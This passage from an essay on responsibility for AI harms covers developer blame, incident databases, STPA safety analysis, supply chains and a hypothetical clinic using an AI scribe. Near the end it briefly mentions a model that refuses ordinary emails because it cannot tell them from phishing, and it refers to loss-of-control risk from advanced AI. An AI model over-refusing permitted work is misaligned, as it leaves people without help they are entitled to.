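| It handles sensitive data | Yes, real people's faces | Yes, private conversations |
| The developer has little control over users, or knowledge of them | Yes, anyone can download it | Only partly, since the provider has accounts and terms of use |
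| It has a special purpose | Yes | No |

The face-swapping program is an easy case because all five features point the same way, but the language model is harder. Wolf and colleagues say that the features are not a checklist, and they do not weight them, so a majority of "yes" answers does not decide the case. *When AI Moves Downstream*, a later paper by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, considers whether a language model's general purpose might take its developers out of the chain. The paper concludes that it does not, mainly because the developers choose the training data, and therefore whose views and prejudices the model learns.

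Another reason to give less weight to a chatbot's general purpose is that it responds to the content of what people type. It answers a confession of suicidal thoughts differently from a question about a spreadsheet. A touchscreen driver, the standard example of general software, works the same way in every app. Wolf and colleagues discuss a similar case, the part of an operating system that moves data in and out of memory. They do not hold its developers responsible, because it treats all data alike, including sensitive data. If it inspected the data and treated sensitive material differently, they think its developers might be responsible. By this reasoning, a chatbot's developers are much less like a driver's developers than the word "general" suggests.

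### Less control, more responsibility?

The most contested part of the scheme is the claim that developers with less control over their users bear more responsibility. In an example from Wolf and colleagues, a professor writes software to demonstrate a hacking technique. She bears less responsibility for later attacks if she shows it only to a class of security professionals than if she carelessly posts it on a public website. Grodzinsky and colleagues apply this to open source, where the lack of control "increases their ethical responsibility even in the absence of ethical failures".

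*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on open source and AI, takes the opposite view, that people are responsible for what they control. Its example is Drupal, a program for building websites. The essay argues that the Drupal project is not responsible merely because somebody used its code. But it holds the project's security team responsible for when it tells the public about a flaw, because the team controls that timing and it can give site owners a fair chance to protect themselves.

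The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. The professor controls whether she posts the code, even though she does not control the attackers. Posting it is worse than showing it to a class because it is more dangerous, and part of the danger is that she cannot control what happens afterward. A more defensible claim would be that a developer must take more care before giving up control of something risky.

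Taken literally, the original claim has the strange implication that xAI, which could change Grok for everyone within days, was less responsible for Grok's images than it would have been if it had released the model's weights. Grodzinsky and colleagues have an answer to this, because they regard a failure to limit harm as an ethical failure in itself and intend the scheme for cases without clear failures.

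The scheme works less well when many products come between a piece of code and the harm. Wolf and colleagues say that the developer's responsibility decreases with each added product, because the users and uses become harder to predict. But the developer also has less control, which is supposed to increase responsibility. The scheme would work better if it separated knowledge of users from control over them, because knowing that some users are dangerous gives a developer a reason to act, and control determines what the developer can do.

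### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials, which *The Problem of Many Hands* lists among its sources. In a 1996 essay abstracted on PhilArchive, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, along with bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without liability for it. In earlier work that Wolf and colleagues summarise, she had widened the conditions for responsibility so that a person's action need only be one significant cause of the harm, and carelessness can be enough even if the person did not intend it.

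*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) considers harm that arises from many individually innocent actions. Floridi argues that someone who intends an action does not necessarily intend what it causes, so an ethics that looks only at intentions will find nobody responsible for such harm. He proposes that everyone whose action helped to cause it should be fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they had no part in it. He compares this to training a neural network, in which a program works backwards from an error to adjust the connections that produced it. The purpose is to improve the next result, so everyone has to know the rule beforehand.

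Two Dutch court cases show how he would limit it. Traffic rules allowed at most two cyclists to ride side by side, and in 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists riding abreast responsible because any of them could easily have ended the violation. On one river, the rules allowed at most three boats to moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible because moving would have been much harder for the other three.

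A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the product at any time. The developer of a downloadable program loses that control after release, but could have changed the program or withheld it beforehand.

Floridi's theory fits some changes of use better than others. In Wisconsin, a company sold a risk score, a department attached it to reports and a judge read it, and each could regard this as ordinary work. If they had all known that they would be answerable for the sentence, one of them might have asked whether the score was suitable for sentencing. A man who makes a sexual video of a colleague does something wrong regardless of what others do, so the theory is not needed to explain his wrongdoing, though it can still apply to the people who supplied his software.

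### Intending, foreseeing and being able to foresee

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) sets out the usual conditions for blame. A person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it, had some control over whether it happened, and knew or should have known that it could result. Within these conditions, a developer's state of mind makes a large difference.

Someone who builds a website to turn photographs of women into fake nudes intends the harm, so they cannot defend it by arguing that its good uses outweigh the bad.

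Developers can also foresee a harm without wanting it. The makers of Faceswap, an open-source program, wrote in a manifesto reproduced in Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes* that they were "very troubled" by unethical uses of it. This is evidence that they did not intend those uses and proof that they knew about them. Knowing about harmful uses does not automatically make a release wrong. Carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that people will die in them. But the developers do owe an explanation of what good the product does and what they did to reduce the harm.

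With this kind of foresight, a developer can usually estimate how many harms will occur but not who will be involved. If one in 1,000 downloads leads to a sexual deepfake, a developer with 50,000 downloads can expect about 50 of them without knowing who will make them or whom they will show. The developer cannot warn the victims, but can change the program that all 50,000 people download.

Blame is hardest to judge when a developer could have foreseen a harm but did not. Goetze describes two views of when such ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman holds that it must result from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. For George Sher, it is enough that the ignorance comes from the person's own beliefs, desires and habits. The technical lead who liked to turn a blind eye might escape blame on Zimmerman's view if he sincerely believed that engineers should stay away from customers.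 He might still be to blame on Sher's view, because his lack of curiosity is part of who he is. Sher's view seems better suited to software teams, because few people decide not to ask what their work is for while knowing that this is wrong.

A developer is not to blame for a use that nobody could have foreseen, but luck still affects whether the developer has a victim to think about. Two teams may take the same precautions and release similar programs, and a stalker may happen to pick only one of the programs. Both teams' conduct still deserves the same judgement.

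### Duties that do not depend on blame

Goetze's own theory is about what that team should do. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin. The parents did not do it and may not be to blame, but people would expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is all right and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have misunderstood something about being a parent. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility and thinks that computing professionals have it for the systems they create. It comes from a tie that Goetze calls moral entanglement, which can be strong or weak. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) gives the examples of a parent's tie to a badly behaved toddler and a citizen's weaker tie to a state that has done wrong. The developers of a face-swapping program probably have a tie more like the parent's,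 while the developer of a mathematics library used in it probably has one more like the citizen's.

Grodzinsky and colleagues accept the idea but worry that it could excuse developers too easily. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that the company felt "awful" about a bug that had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. He traced the bug to an open-source library. Grodzinsky and colleagues think developers who did not look for problems before a release deserve direct blame, even if they later express regret.

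Other philosophers doubt that finding someone to blame is so important. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that some harms caused by such machines are blameless, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in another abstract on PhilArchive, see a reason to welcome cases in which nobody is responsible, since it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing. Neither argument removes the need to prevent the next harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) treats the absence of anyone aware, capable and motivated enough to prevent it as a separate problem. That problem is more serious for future victims than having nobody to blame.

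A developer can prevent harm most easily before a release, but can still inform people afterwards. Drupal's security team cannot repair anybody's website, so it prepares a fix and tells site owners to install it. The makers of a face-swapping program could publish a tool that recognises its output. Once somebody has been harmed, the makers could help to repair the damage, for instance by confirming to the victim's employer that a video is fake.

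Informing people is difficult when nobody knows who comes next in the chain. Widder and Nafus suggest that a model card could travel with the model, and that each company could add what it has learned about the model's flaws and uses. Somebody would probably have to insist on this in contracts, since Whisper's warning got weaker as other companies passed the model on. A more radical approach is to build software with the people it will affect. One team spent 19 months in weekly meetings with community health workers in North Carolina, and more time after that, to create a patient intake form. Software made this way is less likely to end up in the wrong setting, but few developers could afford to make everything like that.

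### What wide responsibility could deter

Floridi acknowledges that his rule could make people too cautious. If every contributor is fully responsible for the outcome, some people will refuse to contribute, mostly the careful ones. A prudent cyclist may stop riding in pairs, while a reckless one keeps riding with others. In open source, the volunteers most troubled by misuse might leave a project to those who are not. Floridi suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, similar to insurance. It would also help to ask less of people who can do less. An unpaid volunteer cannot investigate thousands of users, but can read a crash report that mentions pornography.

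Goetze points out that praise and blame depend on the same conditions, so an account that makes developers answerable for bad uses should also let them take credit for good ones. That would make wide responsibility less discouraging. It also counts against the neutral-tool argument, because developers who are proud of the satire and film effects people make with their program cannot consistently say that what people make with it has nothing to do with them.

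The other objection is that blaming developers excuses the person who chose to do harm. But several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, as the three Dutch cyclists were. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague chose her and knew that she had not agreed, and he is no less to blame because the tool lacked a filter. The more serious risk is a practical one, that campaigners and investigators may pursue the developer because it is easier, since a developer often has a name and an address while the user is anonymous.

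The objection also assumes that a user chose to do harm. A doctor who signs a note containing an invented drug did not choose the error, though she may have been careless. In Adam Raine's case, the user was the person harmed.

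## How to analyse the whole system in use

If a doctor signs a note without noticing an invented drug because she has only two minutes per note, neither blaming her nor testing the transcription software will reveal the cause. Safety engineers who work on aircraft and power plants treat safety as a property of the whole system rather than of any single part. In the opinion piece *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) applies this idea to AI and argues that a technically sound model can still do harm in an institution with bad incentives or weak oversight. If he is right, testing the model alone cannot establish that an AI system is safe or fair.

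One of Terren's examples shows the limits of the claim. He describes a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, and he blames past hiring decisions and poor oversight, not a technical failure. But testers could have found this fault by giving the model pairs of CVs that differed only in the college. Testing can therefore show that a model is unfit for a use. It is still worth examining whether a model can pass such tests and be unfit anyway, for example by looking for cases where the model worked but harm still happened.

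### Harm without a malfunction

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for patterns in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. CSET had already examined more than 200 incidents in depth. From these she derived six ways in which AI leads to harm, then checked them against a new random sample of 200:

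- harm by design, when a developer builds a system to do harm;
- misuse, when a user does deliberate harm with a system that its developer did not mean for that;
- attacks on the AI system itself;
- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias;
- failures of human oversight, when the people checking the output miss a problem or do not act on it;
- integration harm, when a working system does damage as a side effect of the setting.

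The Chicago police's use of ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound, is an example of integration harm. They introduced it in 2016, and a later evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers therefore took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to make an arrest. Better gunshot detection would not have solved this problem, because even a correct alert takes an officer away from other calls.

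In another case, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people sitting English tests on behalf of visa applicants. The software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to confirm a flag before ETS declared a test invalid, and reviewers confirmed more than half of the flags. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Testing the software alone might well have exposed its error rate, but it would not have shown how readily the reviewers would agree with it.

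AI failures were the most common mechanism in the random sample, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. The other 111 had no recorded failure of the AI. This supports the claim, though less strongly than it might seem, because developers can prevent some misuse by changing the model. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm.

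Her categories also hide some changes of use. She classes COMPAS as an AI failure because of its uneven error rates, so its move from treatment decisions to sentencing is not counted. She defines misuse as only deliberate harm, so she has no separate category for a court that adopts an unsuitable tool in good faith. She does think the many failures suggest that organisations are using AI for purposes it cannot yet serve reliably.

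Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". She bases this on the many cases involving simple, single-purpose software, such as a Starbucks scheduling program that gave staff unpredictable hours, rather than on a calculated correlation. These cases are a good reason not to regulate only the largest models, but incidents recorded up to 2025 are weak evidence of what more capable AI agents might do.

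### How many incidents fall outside the intended purpose

*Whose Risks Count?*, which appeared in November 2026, has a much larger count. It covers 1,901 incidents that researchers could match to company filings, out of 9,001 they had collected for 2016 to 2026. They took 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, and 6,129 from an OECD monitor that groups news reports automatically. They used language models to remove reports that described no actual harm and to merge duplicates.

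Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then coded every incident by written rules and supported each label with a word-for-word quotation. A smaller model independently coded a tenth of the incidents, and a person coded 100. Agreement between Opus and the person was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

One of the labels records whether the harm came from a use within the system's intended purpose, from misuse, or from a use that the coder could not classify. A study of unintended uses needs the totals for this label, but neither the paper nor its appendices give them. The nearest figure is the 3,828 incidents, or 43 per cent, that involved "malicious actors and misuse". That figure includes incidents in which people used a nudifier as its seller intended, and leaves out those in which a well-meaning employer or court put a tool to the wrong use, so the share of incidents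 outside the intended purpose could be higher or lower than 43 per cent.

The researchers have published their labels, so anyone can add them up. The total would need careful interpretation, because under the rules a use counts as within the purpose if it is what the system is "evidently for", which could be almost anything for a general chatbot. The published agreement figures for the two models also do not cover this label.

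Counts of intentional harm don't separate intended from unintended uses either, because people can put a system to an unintended use without meaning harm, as judges did when they read COMPAS scores. MIT's *Incident Overview*, which also uses a language model to classify reports, tags about half of incidents as intentional, whereas Hoffmann found that most were unintentional.

### What press reports leave out

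All these records depend heavily on journalists. They miss unreported incidents and over-represent striking stories about large companies in English-speaking countries. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 matched incidents. The damage in Chicago was especially hard to see because it consisted of slightly slower responses to many calls, and it was found only when someone analysed years of data.

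The records also lag behind the harm. Where *Whose Risks Count?* gives both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date in the database is 117 days. Trends are hard to interpret too. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. No database counts harmless uses, so none can show how risky a system is to use. Incident records can prove that a kind of harm happens, but anyone about to put a system to a new use needs a way to find dangers that have not yet been reported.

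### The four steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Older methods of safety analysis looked for parts that might break or people who might make a mistake. In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating accidents as failures of control instead. She and John Thomas developed this idea into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps.

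1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is the violation of something that a person with a stake in the system values. A hazard is a state of the system that could cause one. For builders repairing a roof, a death is a loss, and a worker near an unprotected edge is in a hazardous state. The analysts also draw a boundary around what somebody involved can control, so the builders can fence this roof but not the neighbour's.
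2. They draw the control structure. Each controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on something and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of what is going on.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. For every action in the diagram, they ask when taking it, not taking it or taking it at the wrong time would create a hazard.
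4. They look for causes, such as missing feedback or a mistaken process model, and write requirements that would prevent them.

STPA can find hazards even when nothing in the system has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI in a system may be operating "exactly as it was trained" and still create a hazard. STPA can also cover fairness, because analysts decide what counts as a loss. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness as an example.

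### Three trials on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a Dutch program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each case. The steps needed little adaptation, although the losses they considered went well beyond injury and included patients' privacy and artists' creativity.

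Some of the dangers they found would be easy to miss in a test. The team preparing the data for the sepsis program might include clinical measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then score very well on past cases and still be nearly useless as an early warning, because it would mostly detect cases the doctor already suspected.

They also found that the program's place in the diagram depends on the hospital's rules. If doctors may ignore the alert, it is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the program controls the doctors. A false alarm therefore has different consequences in the two hospitals, even though the code is identical.

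Missing feedback between teams was a common cause of danger in all three cases, for instance when developers train a model on data that another group collected years earlier. Rismani and colleagues do not claim to have found every danger. For the sepsis program they relied mainly on one published paper and a preliminary meeting with a developer, and for the image generators they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The trials show that the method can produce a plausible list of dangers, but they did not test whether acting on the list reduces harm.

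### A clinic with an AI scribe

A hypothetical clinic whose doctors use an AI scribe shows how the steps fit together. The losses to prevent are injury from wrong treatment and worse records for patients with speech difficulties. The hazard is a signed note that contains a false statement about a patient's condition or treatment.

The clinic's manager is at the top of the control structure. She bought the scribe, sets the length of appointments and decides whether the clinic keeps recordings. The doctor is below her, and edits and signs each draft. The signed note influences what the next doctor prescribes. The scribe's supplier can change the software through updates.

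Information also flows back up. The doctor compares the draft with her memory of the conversation. The manager sees how many minutes the scribe saves and how much of each draft the doctors change. The supplier receives the doctors' edits.

Two unsafe actions stand out:

- The doctor signs a draft that contains an invented drug, without comparing it with what she remembers.
- The manager shortens appointments when nobody knows how many errors reach the signed notes.

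The manager's decision makes the doctor's mistake more likely, but it is reasonable given what she can see. The doctors make few edits, and she takes this as a sign that the drafts are accurate. She gets no feedback on how the signed notes compare with what people actually said. If the scribe erases the audio, as Nabla's normally does, nobody can make that comparison later.

Suppose the clinic produces 20,000 notes a year, and 2 per cent of the drafts contain a dangerous false statement. The table shows how many of those statements go uncaught under different conditions.

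| Conditions | Faulty drafts | Share that doctors catch | Faulty signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, enough time to check | 400 | 90 per cent | 40 |
| Original software, shorter appointments | 400 | 50 per cent | 200 |
| Better software, shorter appointments, more trust in it | 200 | 30 per cent | 140 |

A model test would give the same result for the first two rows, though the second has five times as many faulty notes. The software in the third row would score best, though patients are much safer under the conditions in the first. But the clinic needs a model test to fill in the column of faulty drafts and to find out whether patients who pause a lot get more faulty drafts.

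The clinic could supply the missing feedback by keeping the audio of some randomly chosen consultations, with the patients' consent, and having a second person compare it with the signed notes. If 1 per cent of signed notes are faulty, as in the second row, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one faulty note, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. With less work, the clinic could plant known errors in a few drafts and count how many the doctors catch. The software would have to remove any errors they miss before the note enters the record. This would measure the doctors' checking directly, though they might resent it.

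### How faults pass between suppliers

A clinic may deal with only one supplier even when several organisations built the product. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical transcription app built on a language model that one company trains and another adapts with data from two hospitals. The app's developer knows these direct suppliers but may not know how they are connected. If some of the hospital data had already been used to train the original model, the app might be overconfident about similar patients, and its developer would have no reason to check for this.

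Hopkins and colleagues tested what happens to explanations when a decision depends on a chain of models from different companies. In their example, an employer has to explain why its hiring tool rejected someone whose application other companies' models had already processed. The explanation estimates how much a small change in each fact about the applicant would change the result. Because the employer cannot examine its suppliers' models directly, it has to combine the suppliers' explanations with its own.

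Each company's explanation is slightly wrong, and the errors can compound. Hopkins and colleagues proved that the error can grow exponentially with the number of links. If each handover multiplied the error by 1.5, three handovers would multiply it by about 3.4, before counting the new errors added on the way. In their simulations with chains of small neural networks, the longer and wider the chain, the less the combined explanation resembled one made with access to every model. Applicants who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

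A second experiment concerned choices that a buyer cannot easily undo. The researchers trained more than 10,000 models to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. Their stand-in for fairness was that the background, land or water, should not affect the answer. They trained base models with different amounts of pressure to be fair, then adapted them using separate fairness goals.

An adapted model did not necessarily keep the fairness of its base model. But the more strongly the researchers had constrained the base model, the more accuracy the adapted model lost for a given level of fairness. The base model's goal also mattered more than the goal set during adaptation. Hopkins and colleagues do not see this as a reason to avoid fairness training, because they expect other early design choices to have similar effects.

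The experiments undermine the idea that a buyer can approve each component separately and assume the combination will work, but they used artificial data and bird photographs, so they cannot show how often faults pass between real companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* adds that AI supply chains lack the separable parts and backups that make it easier to isolate a fault in an ordinary supply chain. For example, the maker of an AI scribe cannot take one hospital's data out of a trained model the way a carmaker can take out a faulty brake and send it back.

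### Monitoring and reassessment after release

Terren objects that the post-release monitoring the EU's AI Act will require depends mostly on the provider and focuses on technical compliance and serious incidents. The clinic's supplier, for example, could record every software error and never learn that the manager had shortened appointments, so the clinic has to monitor its own part of the system.

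The analysis should also record near misses. When a doctor deletes an invented drug from an AI-generated draft, nobody is hurt and no journalist hears of it, but the supplier and other clinics could learn from it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. A useful report would include what the draft contained, which version of the software produced it and how the doctor noticed the error.

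Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a US government workshop, suggests a federal collection of first-hand reports and a channel for anonymous ones. It also suggests keeping a database of AI systems before anything goes wrong. If that database recorded each system's purpose, investigators could see whether the purpose had changed. If they also had figures on how much each system was used, they could calculate incident rates.

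Monitoring designed for one purpose can miss the dangers of another. Suppose the clinic starts to search its notes automatically to decide whom to invite for cancer screening. The scribe and its error rate have not changed, but if it leaves a family history of cancer out of a note, the search now excludes that patient without a doctor reading the note first. The clinic would need to repeat the analysis from the first step, because there is a new loss to prevent and a doctor no longer checks the note before it is used.

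Hoffmann recommends a separate impact assessment for each use. In practice, the clinic needs a short list of events that trigger one, such as a new decision based on the notes, a new group of patients, a major software update or the removal of a human check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a comparable rule for advanced AI. If a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards, the system must detect this, and either the safeguards must be strengthened or the model restricted. Under such a rule, the clinic would not search the notes for screening purposes until someone had checked what the notes leave out.

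People who never use the software should have a say in the reassessment. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) argue in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that developers need to consider a wider range of uses and of affected people, including non-users. For example, a patient could tell the clinic that she mentions her family history only when a doctor asks, which the supplier and the manager may not know.

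### Boundaries, costs and gaps in knowledge

An obvious weakness of this kind of analysis is that the analysts choose the boundary. The clinic's manager could draw it around only the doctor and the software, then blame the doctor for signing too fast. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect the result and that a poor analysis can give false assurance. Their definition of a boundary suggests a partial remedy, which is to widen it until it includes someone who could prevent each hazard. The manager could prevent rushed signatures, so she belongs in the diagram. An outsider, or failing that, one of the doctors, should check where she has drawn the boundary.

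A more practical obstacle is the amount of work. A system of five components, where each can act on every other, has 20 possible actions. Asking about three kinds of timing or omission for each gives 60 questions before anyone considers the circumstances. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes that language models take over some of the repetitive paperwork. That could help, but a tired engineer can approve a fluent hazard list without checking it properly, just as a tired doctor can with a fluent note.

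Most clinics could not afford a full analysis of their own, and they do not need one. A professional body could analyse a typical clinic once, and each clinic would then add what is different about its own staff, patients and uses. Even a quick analysis of one serious loss is much better than none.

Neither approach lets anyone see the whole supply chain, but a diagram can at least show which parts are unknown. If the clinic does not know who supplies the underlying model or when it changes, it can ask for that information in the contract. A small clinic may not get it, and would then have to rely on checking the finished notes, which catches errors from any source but does not reveal their cause.

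### Privacy, and harms to stop in the model

Feedback about how people use a system often includes personal information, so collecting it can conflict with their privacy. The clinic can avoid most of this conflict by taking a small sample of recordings with consent and deleting it after the check. The conflict is harder to avoid with general chatbots, because the provider may be the only organisation able to notice that a conversation has become dangerous.

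Far fewer objections apply to monitoring officials who use AI on other people. A log of a police officer's licence-plate searches is a record of official work, and keeping it is in the interest of the people whose cars he looks up. The logs still need protection because they contain the plate numbers.

Some harms are better dealt with in the model. A developer should prevent an image generator from producing sexual images of children without first analysing each user's circumstances, because no circumstances make such images acceptable. The update to Whisper that apparently removed most of its known fabrications also protected people in settings that OpenAI had never heard of. But Hoffmann points out that a model usually lacks the context to recognise malicious intent. A phishing email looks much like an ordinary one, so a model that refuses to write phishing emails will often refuse to write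 ordinary ones too.

This suggests a rough division of work. Developers should block outputs that are harmful in nearly every use and reduce errors that matter everywhere. Deployers should deal with dangers that depend on who uses the output and for what. This division works less well for suicidal users of chatbots, because there may be no deployer between them and the company that built the model.

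### Whether the analysis prevents harm

The most encouraging evidence comes from ordinary software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But this is an estimate made in hindsight, and it concerns service failures, not harm from AI.

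Some evidence also suggests that publicity about safety can help. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study that found injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. It also cites an audit that published the error gaps of commercial AI products, whose providers then narrowed them. The audit is also evidence for testing models, since the companies improved a measured property of their software. Neither study tested the kind of analysis described here.

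No controlled study appears to have tested whether STPA, or any other whole-system analysis, reduces harm to people from AI. Researchers could run one on AI scribes by randomly choosing some clinics to carry out the analysis and act on it, then comparing signed notes with recordings at all the clinics. They would need to check roughly 4,700 notes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in faulty notes from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and more if errors cluster in particular clinics.
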